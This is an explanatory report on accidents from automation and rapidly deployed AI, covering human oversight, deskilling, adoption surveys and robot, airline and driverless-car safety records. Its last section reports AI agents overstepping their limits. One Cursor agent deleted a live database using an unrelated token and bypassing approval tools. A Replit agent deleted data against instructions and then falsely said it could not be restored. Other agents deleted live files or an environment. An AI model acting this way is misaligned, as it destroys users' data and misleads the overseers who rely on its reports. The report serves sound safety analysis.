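# Accidents from Rapidly Deployed AI in Industry and the Case for Keeping Human Oversight and Skill

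## Automation, human oversight and how fast industry is adopting AI

Automation means that a machine or program does all or part of a task that a person did before. Chemical plants and airlines have used it for decades, and psychologists have spent about as long studying how it affects the people who stay on to supervise. In the past few years, companies have extended it to work that older programs could not do, such as changing live software or proposing new settings for an industrial process. AI agents now do some of that work. These are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. An agent told to fix a slow website may read the logs, edit the code and restart the server before anyone checks its work.

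The concern about rapid adoption is that companies put AI into their operations faster than anyone learns how it fails, and leave people to watch it. The watchers' attention drifts because the system is nearly always right, and their skill weakens because they no longer do the job themselves. If the system then fails in a way nobody foresaw, no one on duty is able to stop it. Any of these steps can turn out to be false in a given workplace. For example, a machine that shuts itself down safely doesn't need anyone to intervene, and workers who still do the job by hand every week keep their skill.

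The chain ends in an operational accident, meaning unintended harm to people, property, data or service during the normal use of a system, excluding hacking and sabotage. In one real case, an AI agent wiped a customer database while tidying it. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, is the slow part of the process, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI causes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, judged the early field evidence consistent with such a loss but left the question open. They also found little sign yet in labour-market data of people moving from doing work to checking it, a shift that experiments favour.

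### Four functions and three kinds of supervision

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

These labels fit single tasks better than whole systems, because a task has parts that a company can automate separately. In 2000, the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay under a limit, gathering information means reading the thermometers and flow meters. Analysis means working out whether the temperature is heading for the limit and how soon it will get there. The third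 part is choosing an action, such as slowing the feed or opening the cooling valve, and the fourth is making that change.

A plant's instruments may collect every reading automatically while an operator interprets the readings and decides what to do. If the plant adds a program that forecasts the temperature, the program takes over that analysis, but the operator still decides. A program that recommends opening a valve by a tenth takes over most of the decision too, and if it also moves the valve, the operator mostly just watches on an ordinary day.

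Automation also comes in degrees. The three authors used a ten-level scale for choosing and carrying out an action. At level one the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level ten it acts and ignores the person. The difference between levels five and six matters when the operator is distracted. If the computer suggests opening a valve and the operator doesn't respond, the valve stays closed at level five but opens at level six once the time to veto runs out.

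### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the best-known account of the difficulty of supervising automated systems. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him, but they can only automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which nobody may have given much thought. In practice, he must check that the automatic controls are working and take over when they are not.

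Bainbridge argues that operators need more skill to take over a process from automation than to run it under ordinary conditions, yet automation leaves them with less. Experienced operators can move a process from one level to another with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth around the target. This kind of skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may control it no better than a novice. By the time operators have to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, and when a gauge jumps they cannot easily tell whether the plant is at fault or they misjudged their last adjustment.

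Knowledge also fades without use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would understand or remember much of what they heard only in a classroom. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not have. The first programmers to review AI-written code are in a similar position to those former manual operators, since they learned to program without AI. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. On manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

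Studies of vigilance, which Bainbridge traced to Mackworth's work of 1950, have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the disturbance, so the readings stay normal and the trend becomes visible only when the process is beyond control.

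Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task, however attentive the person doing it. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should determine whether to accept the result.

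Bainbridge based this argument on laboratory and simulator studies and on knowledge of plants, not on a count of accidents. She did not conclude that companies should automate less. Where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, she wanted it to stop automatically. Where a failure unfolds in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice. The problem is worst when a process rarely needs a person but then needs one urgently, so she suggested that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training.

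The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work, where agents do the job and a human operator monitors them. The argument only partly transfers. Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and a programmer reviewing an agent's proposed change before it goes live may have hours, while a reactor operator has minutes. But an agent's work can be harder to check. Engineers could in principle write down what a 1983 controller was supposed to do, whereas a reviewer has no complete set of rules against which to compare the choices of an agent that runs on a language model. The agent can also produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

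### The pace of adoption

The most regular count of AI use by companies comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% of US employer businesses answered yes for the fortnight ending on 16 November 2025, 21.8% for the one ending on 26 July 2026 and 24.6% for the one ending on 4 October, a rise of about two-fifths in less than eleven months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, gathered over the winter, and put use at 18%. The firms' own plans pointed to 22% within six months, close to what the bureau recorded in July. The winter figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use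 AI more.

Earlier figures are harder to compare because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". After it broadened the wording, the share of firms with 250 or more employees that said yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Most of that rise probably reflects the new wording. The later rise, to an average of 40.7% across six surveys in October, does not, because the wording stayed the same over that period.

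The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the questionnaire began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" after a presidential order renamed AI in federal documents. The first two readings with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of businesses that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the changeover, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The early October reading is therefore the last that can safely be compared with those from the previous winter, and even that comparison is weakened because the bureau selects a new sample every year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* dates the end of the old sample to 26 July 2026, so different firms have answered since. The figures show no jump at that point. However, only about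 one business in ten responded over the winter, and those that did may differ in their use of AI from those that did not.

Other surveys give very different adoption rates, and the firms they count as using AI may use it very little. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with 250 or more, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses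 that had been through its training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

The main source on agents is McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, the stage after experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The questionnaire defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to the definition above. The 40% figure is based on 595 respondents. In a random sample of that size the margin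 of error would be about four points, so the rise is probably real. But respondents were giving their impressions of their employers, and they may follow AI more closely than most people.

Most AI agents are not yet used in factories. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents said they were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share among eleven business functions. The 3% understates use in industry, since the respondents include banks, law firms and others that manufacture nothing. Still, it suggests that accidents with agents should for now appear first in software and data. This is consistent with the Census findings, in which Bonney and colleagues found production, distribution and sourcing among the functions least likely to use AI.

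None of these figures measures how much authority the systems hold. A bakery that has a chatbot write its advertisements and a refinery that lets a program move its valves each count as one user of AI. An organisation that is scaling agents may have them draft proposals for a person to sign, or let them change live systems overnight. The closest evidence is in the Census data, where 66% of the businesses using AI said it only assists with tasks and neither replaces nor creates any. That is at odds with the idea that workers already do little but monitor AI, though the answers date from the winter of 2025–26, before much of the growth in use.

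The surveys contain little evidence on human supervision of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations had determined how and when a model's output needs a human in the loop, and found the practice more common among the 6% of respondents who credited AI with the largest gains. This shows that some firms have a rule, but not whether their reviewers catch errors. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers at some firms use AI in their tasks although the firm has not formally adopted it, which is hard to supervise if managers don't know about it.

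## What accident records of earlier automation show

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity. For airlines, exposure is usually flights, for cars it is miles driven, and for factories it is workers or hours worked. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported 51 accidents on about 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million (newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026). The rate for 2024 was 1.42.

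The count of 51 accidents alone doesn't show whether flying is dangerous. If airlines had made a tenth as many flights, the same count would have meant ten times the risk per flight. Counts are especially misleading when a technology is spreading, because total accidents can rise while each machine becomes safer. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, and reports that the country's yearly number is more than twice that of OECD countries. But South Korea also has more robots per factory worker than almost any other country, so this comparison doesn't show that its robots are more dangerous.

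Rates are unstable when the events or the people are few. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on work that roboticists hope to automate, gives the example of elephant trainers, who are so few that a handful of deaths would make the job look extremely deadly. Chance affects the airline figures too. A year with 51 accidents is compatible with a true average of about 38 to 67, so the fall from 54 accidents in 2024 is very weak evidence that flying became safer. Deaths vary even more, and rose from 244 to 394 over the same two years, mainly because of two crashes.

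An accident rate also has to be compared with a baseline. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of surgical robots in the United States that found reports of 144 deaths over more than 1.75 million procedures, or about 82 per million. To know whether the robots made surgery safer, we would need the death rate for the same operations on similar patients without a robot.

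### Industrial robots

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power, and 34 of the 41 involved robots fixed in one place.

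Many of the victims were repairing or cleaning the robot. The records mention maintenance in 24 of the deaths and describe the task in 17 of those. In 12 of the 17, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In an earlier investigation that Layne describes, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Factories usually cage fixed robots, but a cage cannot protect someone who goes inside to fix the robot while the power is on. These tasks are an example of the leftover work that Bainbridge described, because the robot does the routine job and a person deals with whatever stops it.

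Deaths rose only slightly, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. If robot use in the United States grew at anything like that pace, the risk per robot probably fell. But Layne had no figures for how many hours Americans worked near robots, so he could not calculate a rate. Officials mentioned maintenance in 42% of the early deaths and 73% of the later ones. This may only mean that they wrote fuller descriptions, since they also named the type of robot more often, in 53% of the early cases and 91% of the later ones.

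The main weakness of this record is that it depends on what counts as a robot. Layne believed he had missed some deaths, because the census has no separate code for robots and his search left out words such as "manipulator". Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne worked. That is about 50% more deaths than Layne found, over a shorter period, probably because the earlier count used a wider definition. Keyword searches can also pick up irrelevant cases. The list of robot accidents in *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes an employee who died of natural causes.

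Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied nonfatal robot injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, using the reports that employers send OSHA when a worker is hospitalized or loses a body part or an eye. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A company that replaces fixed robots with mobile ones may therefore need different protection for its workers. The reports leave out minor injuries and cover only about half of US workers, according to an estimate in OSHA's *Severe Injury Report*.

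How deadly robot accidents appear depends on who collects the cases. Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's accident database for the keyword "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda et al., 2026) reports 1,076 insurance claims, only one of which led to death benefits. About 85% were for medical care alone or no more than a week off work. The robots were probably similar, but workers claim insurance for cuts and bruises that would never lead to a government investigation.

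The Ohio claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Some of the fall may reflect fewer people working near robots, since Ohio lost many manufacturing jobs over those years and 2020 was a pandemic year.

### Airliners

Airbus divides passenger jets into four generations according to their technology. Third-generation jets, from the 1980s, replaced many dials with screens and added computers that manage the route. The fourth generation began with the Airbus A320 in 1988. In these jets, a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and limits any that would take the aircraft outside safe speeds or angles. Engineers call these limits flight envelope protection.

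Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for fourth-generation jets than for third-generation jets. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, so such a large difference is unlikely to be luck. They had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last ten years of the record, which began after the loss of Air France 447 in 2009.

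The comparison has an obvious bias because Airbus compiles the figures and sells these aircraft. According to Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*, its own jets made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. A bigger problem is that newer jets differ from older ones in more than their controls. They may have better warning systems, and different airlines may fly and maintain them. Third-generation jets were already highly automated, so the figures do not compare automated flying with manual flying. The figures are better evidence for automation that stops pilots from making certain dangerous mistakes but leaves them in charge of the flight.

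Accident counts also depend on which aircraft they include. IATA recorded seven fatal accidents in 2024, whereas Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) gives four, probably because Airbus leaves out propeller aircraft. Airbus recorded none in 2023. A rise from zero to four in one year is weak evidence of a trend, so Airbus averages its rates over ten years.

Some kinds of accident fell much faster than others. Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, which summarises the data up to 2013, describes a dramatic fall in fatal crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Loss-of-control accidents also fell, but aircraft continued to run off runways about as often as before. Manufacturers have since added systems to prevent runway accidents of this kind, and Airbus now reports fewer of them in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation ones.

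These rates do not show what crews did in the accidents that still happened. In 2013 PARC/CAST, a working group set up for the US Federal Aviation Administration, published a study of how pilots use automated flight systems, based on accident investigations, voluntary crew reports and observations of ordinary flights. The group found that pilots made errors when flying by hand and were sometimes confused about which mode the automation was in and what it would do next. It chose many of its cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often such errors happen across all flights or whether the errors had become more common.

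PARC/CAST also found that pilots frequently deal with equipment faults and other hazards before these cause harm. Accident statistics leave out nearly all of these successes, so even if investigators blame pilots for most crashes, the statistics don't show that removing pilots would prevent most crashes.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Driver-assistance systems can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain serious crashes if such a system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. The first set of reports, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90.

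These numbers cannot show that Tesla's system was more dangerous than Honda's, because companies did not have to report how many miles their customers drove with the system on. A system that people use on every journey will be on during more crashes than one they rarely use. Tesla also probably knew about a larger share of its crashes, because many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often depended on a customer or the police to tell them.

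Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because drivers tend to use these systems on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets whoever is driving. A company that compares its crash rate on motorways with the national average for all roads will therefore make its system look safer than it is. A fair test would use the same kinds of road, similar weather and cars of similar age. The required reports are more useful for finding crashes that resemble one another and may share a cause.

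Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, knows how far its cars have travelled. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed comparison of the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to more than 100 million miles.

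The human benchmark came from police-recorded crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. The researchers excluded motorways and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, including those where another car hit a Waymo taxi from behind while it waited at a red light. This comparison is much better than any available for driver assistance. A difference of that size in injury crashes is unlikely to be due to chance.

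Critics have objected that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Those drivers belong in the benchmark if city officials want to know what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but not if someone is choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car. Another weakness is that Waymo's own staff did the analysis, though outsiders can check the crashes against the reports that NHTSA publishes.

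The evidence on deaths is much weaker, as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has often pointed out. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles on average. If no deaths occur in *n* miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at 95% confidence. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, used this to calculate that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. In a small fleet, a single death can raise the rate from zero to far above the human one. An example is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

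When a fleet of driverless cars runs the same software, one flaw can also affect every car at once. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Human drivers do this too, but each makes the mistake separately. With shared software, one update may remove the flaw from the whole fleet.

### Collections of AI incidents

No comparable record exists for AI at work. The best-known sources are the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit cases for editors to review, and an OECD monitor that collects news reports automatically. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, analysed all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025, which were documented in 6,163 reports, mostly from the press. They used a language model to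 sort the incidents, and it classified 286 as having happened at work.

These collections therefore mostly count what journalists write about. A lawyer who cites court cases invented by a chatbot is likely to appear in the news, because court filings are public. A company whose AI agent corrupts its stock records has little reason to tell anyone. A rise in recorded incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that companies are using it more, or that reporters have become more interested in it. The collections also include deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked videos, which is not an operational accident.

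De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues concluded that 83% of workplace incidents stemmed from AI systems whose traits differed from what workers wanted. For example, a lawyer might want a practical system but get an imaginative one. They surveyed 202 workers about the traits they preferred for 171 tasks and used a language model to judge from news reports whether a mismatch had led to each incident. Only 214 of the incidents matched one of these tasks, and all the tasks were done on computers, so the study provides little evidence about accidents in factories.

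The 83% figure also lacks a comparison with AI use that caused no trouble. If about four-fifths of all AI systems at work have traits that workers dislike, about the same share of incidents would involve such systems even if those traits did no harm. The researchers found that incidents involving "fast" AI declined, while those involving "imaginative" AI rose as generative AI spread. These shifts may simply reflect which systems companies were using at the time.

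A security vendor has counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage. Researchers could use that tally to find and check individual cases, but it cannot show how risky agents are. Security vendors also have an interest in making the number look large. To calculate a useful failure rate, researchers would need companies to disclose both their failures and how much their agents did, such as the number of changes the agents made to live systems.

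### Fewer accidents, but different ones

Counts of robot accidents miss much of robots' effect on safety because they cannot include the injuries that robots prevent, such as the back injury a worker may avoid by no longer lifting heavy parts. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, by Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, compares injuries from all causes in US areas with more and fewer robots. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. Areas with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems, which workplace injury rates do not include. In German data, the researchers found less physically demanding work and less disability but no significant effect on mental health.

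The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in China, where VoxDev reports that the number of industrial robots rose by 495% between 2013 and 2019 while workplace accidents fell by around 82%. These national figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between US areas because much else in Chinese workplaces could have changed over those six years.

Amazon's warehouses show how automation can reduce one kind of injury and increase another. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), a study by Brad Greenwood and two colleagues found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots than in those without, but 77% more non-severe ones. Robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which reduced broken bones and bad falls. But workers stood in one place repeating the same movements, and some reported having to pick items two to three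 times as fast. They suffered more sprains and strains, especially around busy periods such as Prime Day.

Other figures from the same company seem to contradict this. Engadget reported that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. Amazon has said that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recorded and lost-time injuries in 2022. Part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since Greenwood and his colleagues called an injury severe if the worker missed work, while Reveal also counted injuries that put workers on lighter duties. The figures also cover different years, and the robotic warehouses may handle different goods.

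The measure of exposure also affects whether injuries appear to have risen or fallen. If the 77% increase is per hour worked, and robots double the number of items each person picks, then non-severe injuries per item fell slightly. Amazon could use that to claim that each delivery had become safer, but workers would care about the risk per hour.

The records suggest that automation often reduces total harm but changes the kinds of accidents that happen. The evidence for a lower total is strongest for airliners and Waymo's taxis, and good for factory robots. The remaining accidents often happen in work that people still do, such as clearing jams or taking over from an autopilot. But most of these systems had gone through years of investigation and redesign, so their records are a poor guide to the first years of a new technology. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries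 that found injuries rose in the first years after industries introduced robots, then fell as safety regulation improved.

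## How AI agents with access to live systems cause outages and data loss

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on a test version of the system deleted the company's live database. The accident is unusually well documented because PocketOS's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts, which agree on most of the steps.

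### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details did not match what the system expected. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway.

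At this point PocketOS needed something that would force the agent to stop and ask, but it had only written instructions. As Crane put it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the standing text that a language model receives before its task. The model usually follows this text, but nothing forces it to.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. A test environment protects live data only if nothing inside it can reach that data, and this token gave the agent access to the live system.

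The token was also far too powerful, since it could do anything in the PocketOS account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower kind. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the choice was not obvious when creating one. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit which projects a program can reach and do little to limit what it can do there. A token for the live project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's data, whereas one that could only change domains would have prevented the accident.

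The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give the service commands. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and a user could have cancelled it in the meantime. Railway had not added this protection to the older API.

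Finally, PocketOS had no separate backup that it could access. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

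Reports differ on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described significant gaps after a partial restoration, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. Both probably relied on Crane's first post. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete, and Abdelwahab also says that the customer has everything back. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* adds that Railway's staff restored the data in about an hour from separate disaster backups. The accident therefore caused days of disruption but, as far as anyone has reported, no permanent loss. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether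 recovery was possible, and the disaster backups had not yet helped the rental firms.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and many news reports repeated its response. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The agent also quoted a rule, but that rule forbade only destructive git commands, which alter the saved history of a program's code, and did not mention storage volumes.

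In The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critic puts more of the blame on PocketOS for letting Cursor work without strict supervision. The critic points out that Cursor asks for approval before using an outside service's tools, unless the user has put them on a list of permitted tools. That is a good reason to keep the list short. But Crane does not say which approvals his team had switched off, and the agent bypassed Railway's tools for agents by writing to the API directly.

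### Two similar deletions

A similar accident happened to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, in July 2025. He was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform, and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that he could not restore the data, which was false. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, a separation that PocketOS lacked nine months later.

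The most detailed case from autumn 2026 is less certain, because it comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One job was to rebuild a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to his live files. The agent's cleanup followed the links and deleted the files they led to.

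A second report, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, explains why the agent was running a cleanup. The developer's own script could not refresh the test folder in place, so the agent wrote a new script to clear it. The new script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it did not cover the folders inside them. The script deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the only copy of the project's saved history, which the developer kept in the same place.

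### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 whose cause is still disputed. In early 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire covered both the newspaper's account and Amazon's reply.

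Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It presumably meant that the role, a named set of permissions, allowed more than it should have. The company said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

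The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it gives no duration beyond calling the interruption brief. The Financial Times included Amazon's explanation of user error in its original story. If both are right, the outage happened because Kiro chose to delete the environment and its role permitted the deletion. Amazon is then right that a correct role would have prevented the outage, and its critics are right that a more cautious choice by Kiro would have too. Amazon is better placed to know what happened, but it sells Kiro, and its statement includes no timeline or logs that outsiders could check.

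They also disagree about a second event. Several employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had contributed to two disruptions in recent months. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon acknowledges a second event, but its correction does not settle whether AI contributed to it.

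### Amazon's retail site

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including an outage of about six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's March 2026 reporting and the company's response. A briefing note for an engineering meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper, which saw both versions of the note, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

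The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also quoted the note as blaming new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established". The article reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this, but its only source was the Financial Times.

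Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

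The correction is specific, and it should count heavily against the idea that AI-written code caused the shop's outage that week. But it covers only one week of incidents, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. Amazon also says the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept if the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. That incident differs from the others in this section because a person made the change, so taking away the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented it.

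The dispute over sign-off may be about wording. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes in about 335 critical retail systems. If the extra checks applied to every change in those systems, Amazon could correctly say it had no new approval rule for AI. But the Financial Times reported that the briefing note tied the sign-off to AI-assisted changes, so either the newspaper misread the note or Amazon did not implement the rule as written.

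If the reset ran for its planned 90 days, it ended in June. By then, Amazon's retail division had adopted six principles for engineering with AI. One was to give up some performance and cost savings "to maintain human understanding and traceability", as Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'* reported. In May, the company closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were using AI needlessly to climb it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* noted that some had reportedly done this with an internal agent that could deploy code. The leaderboard may therefore have encouraged pointless use of a tool that could change live software.

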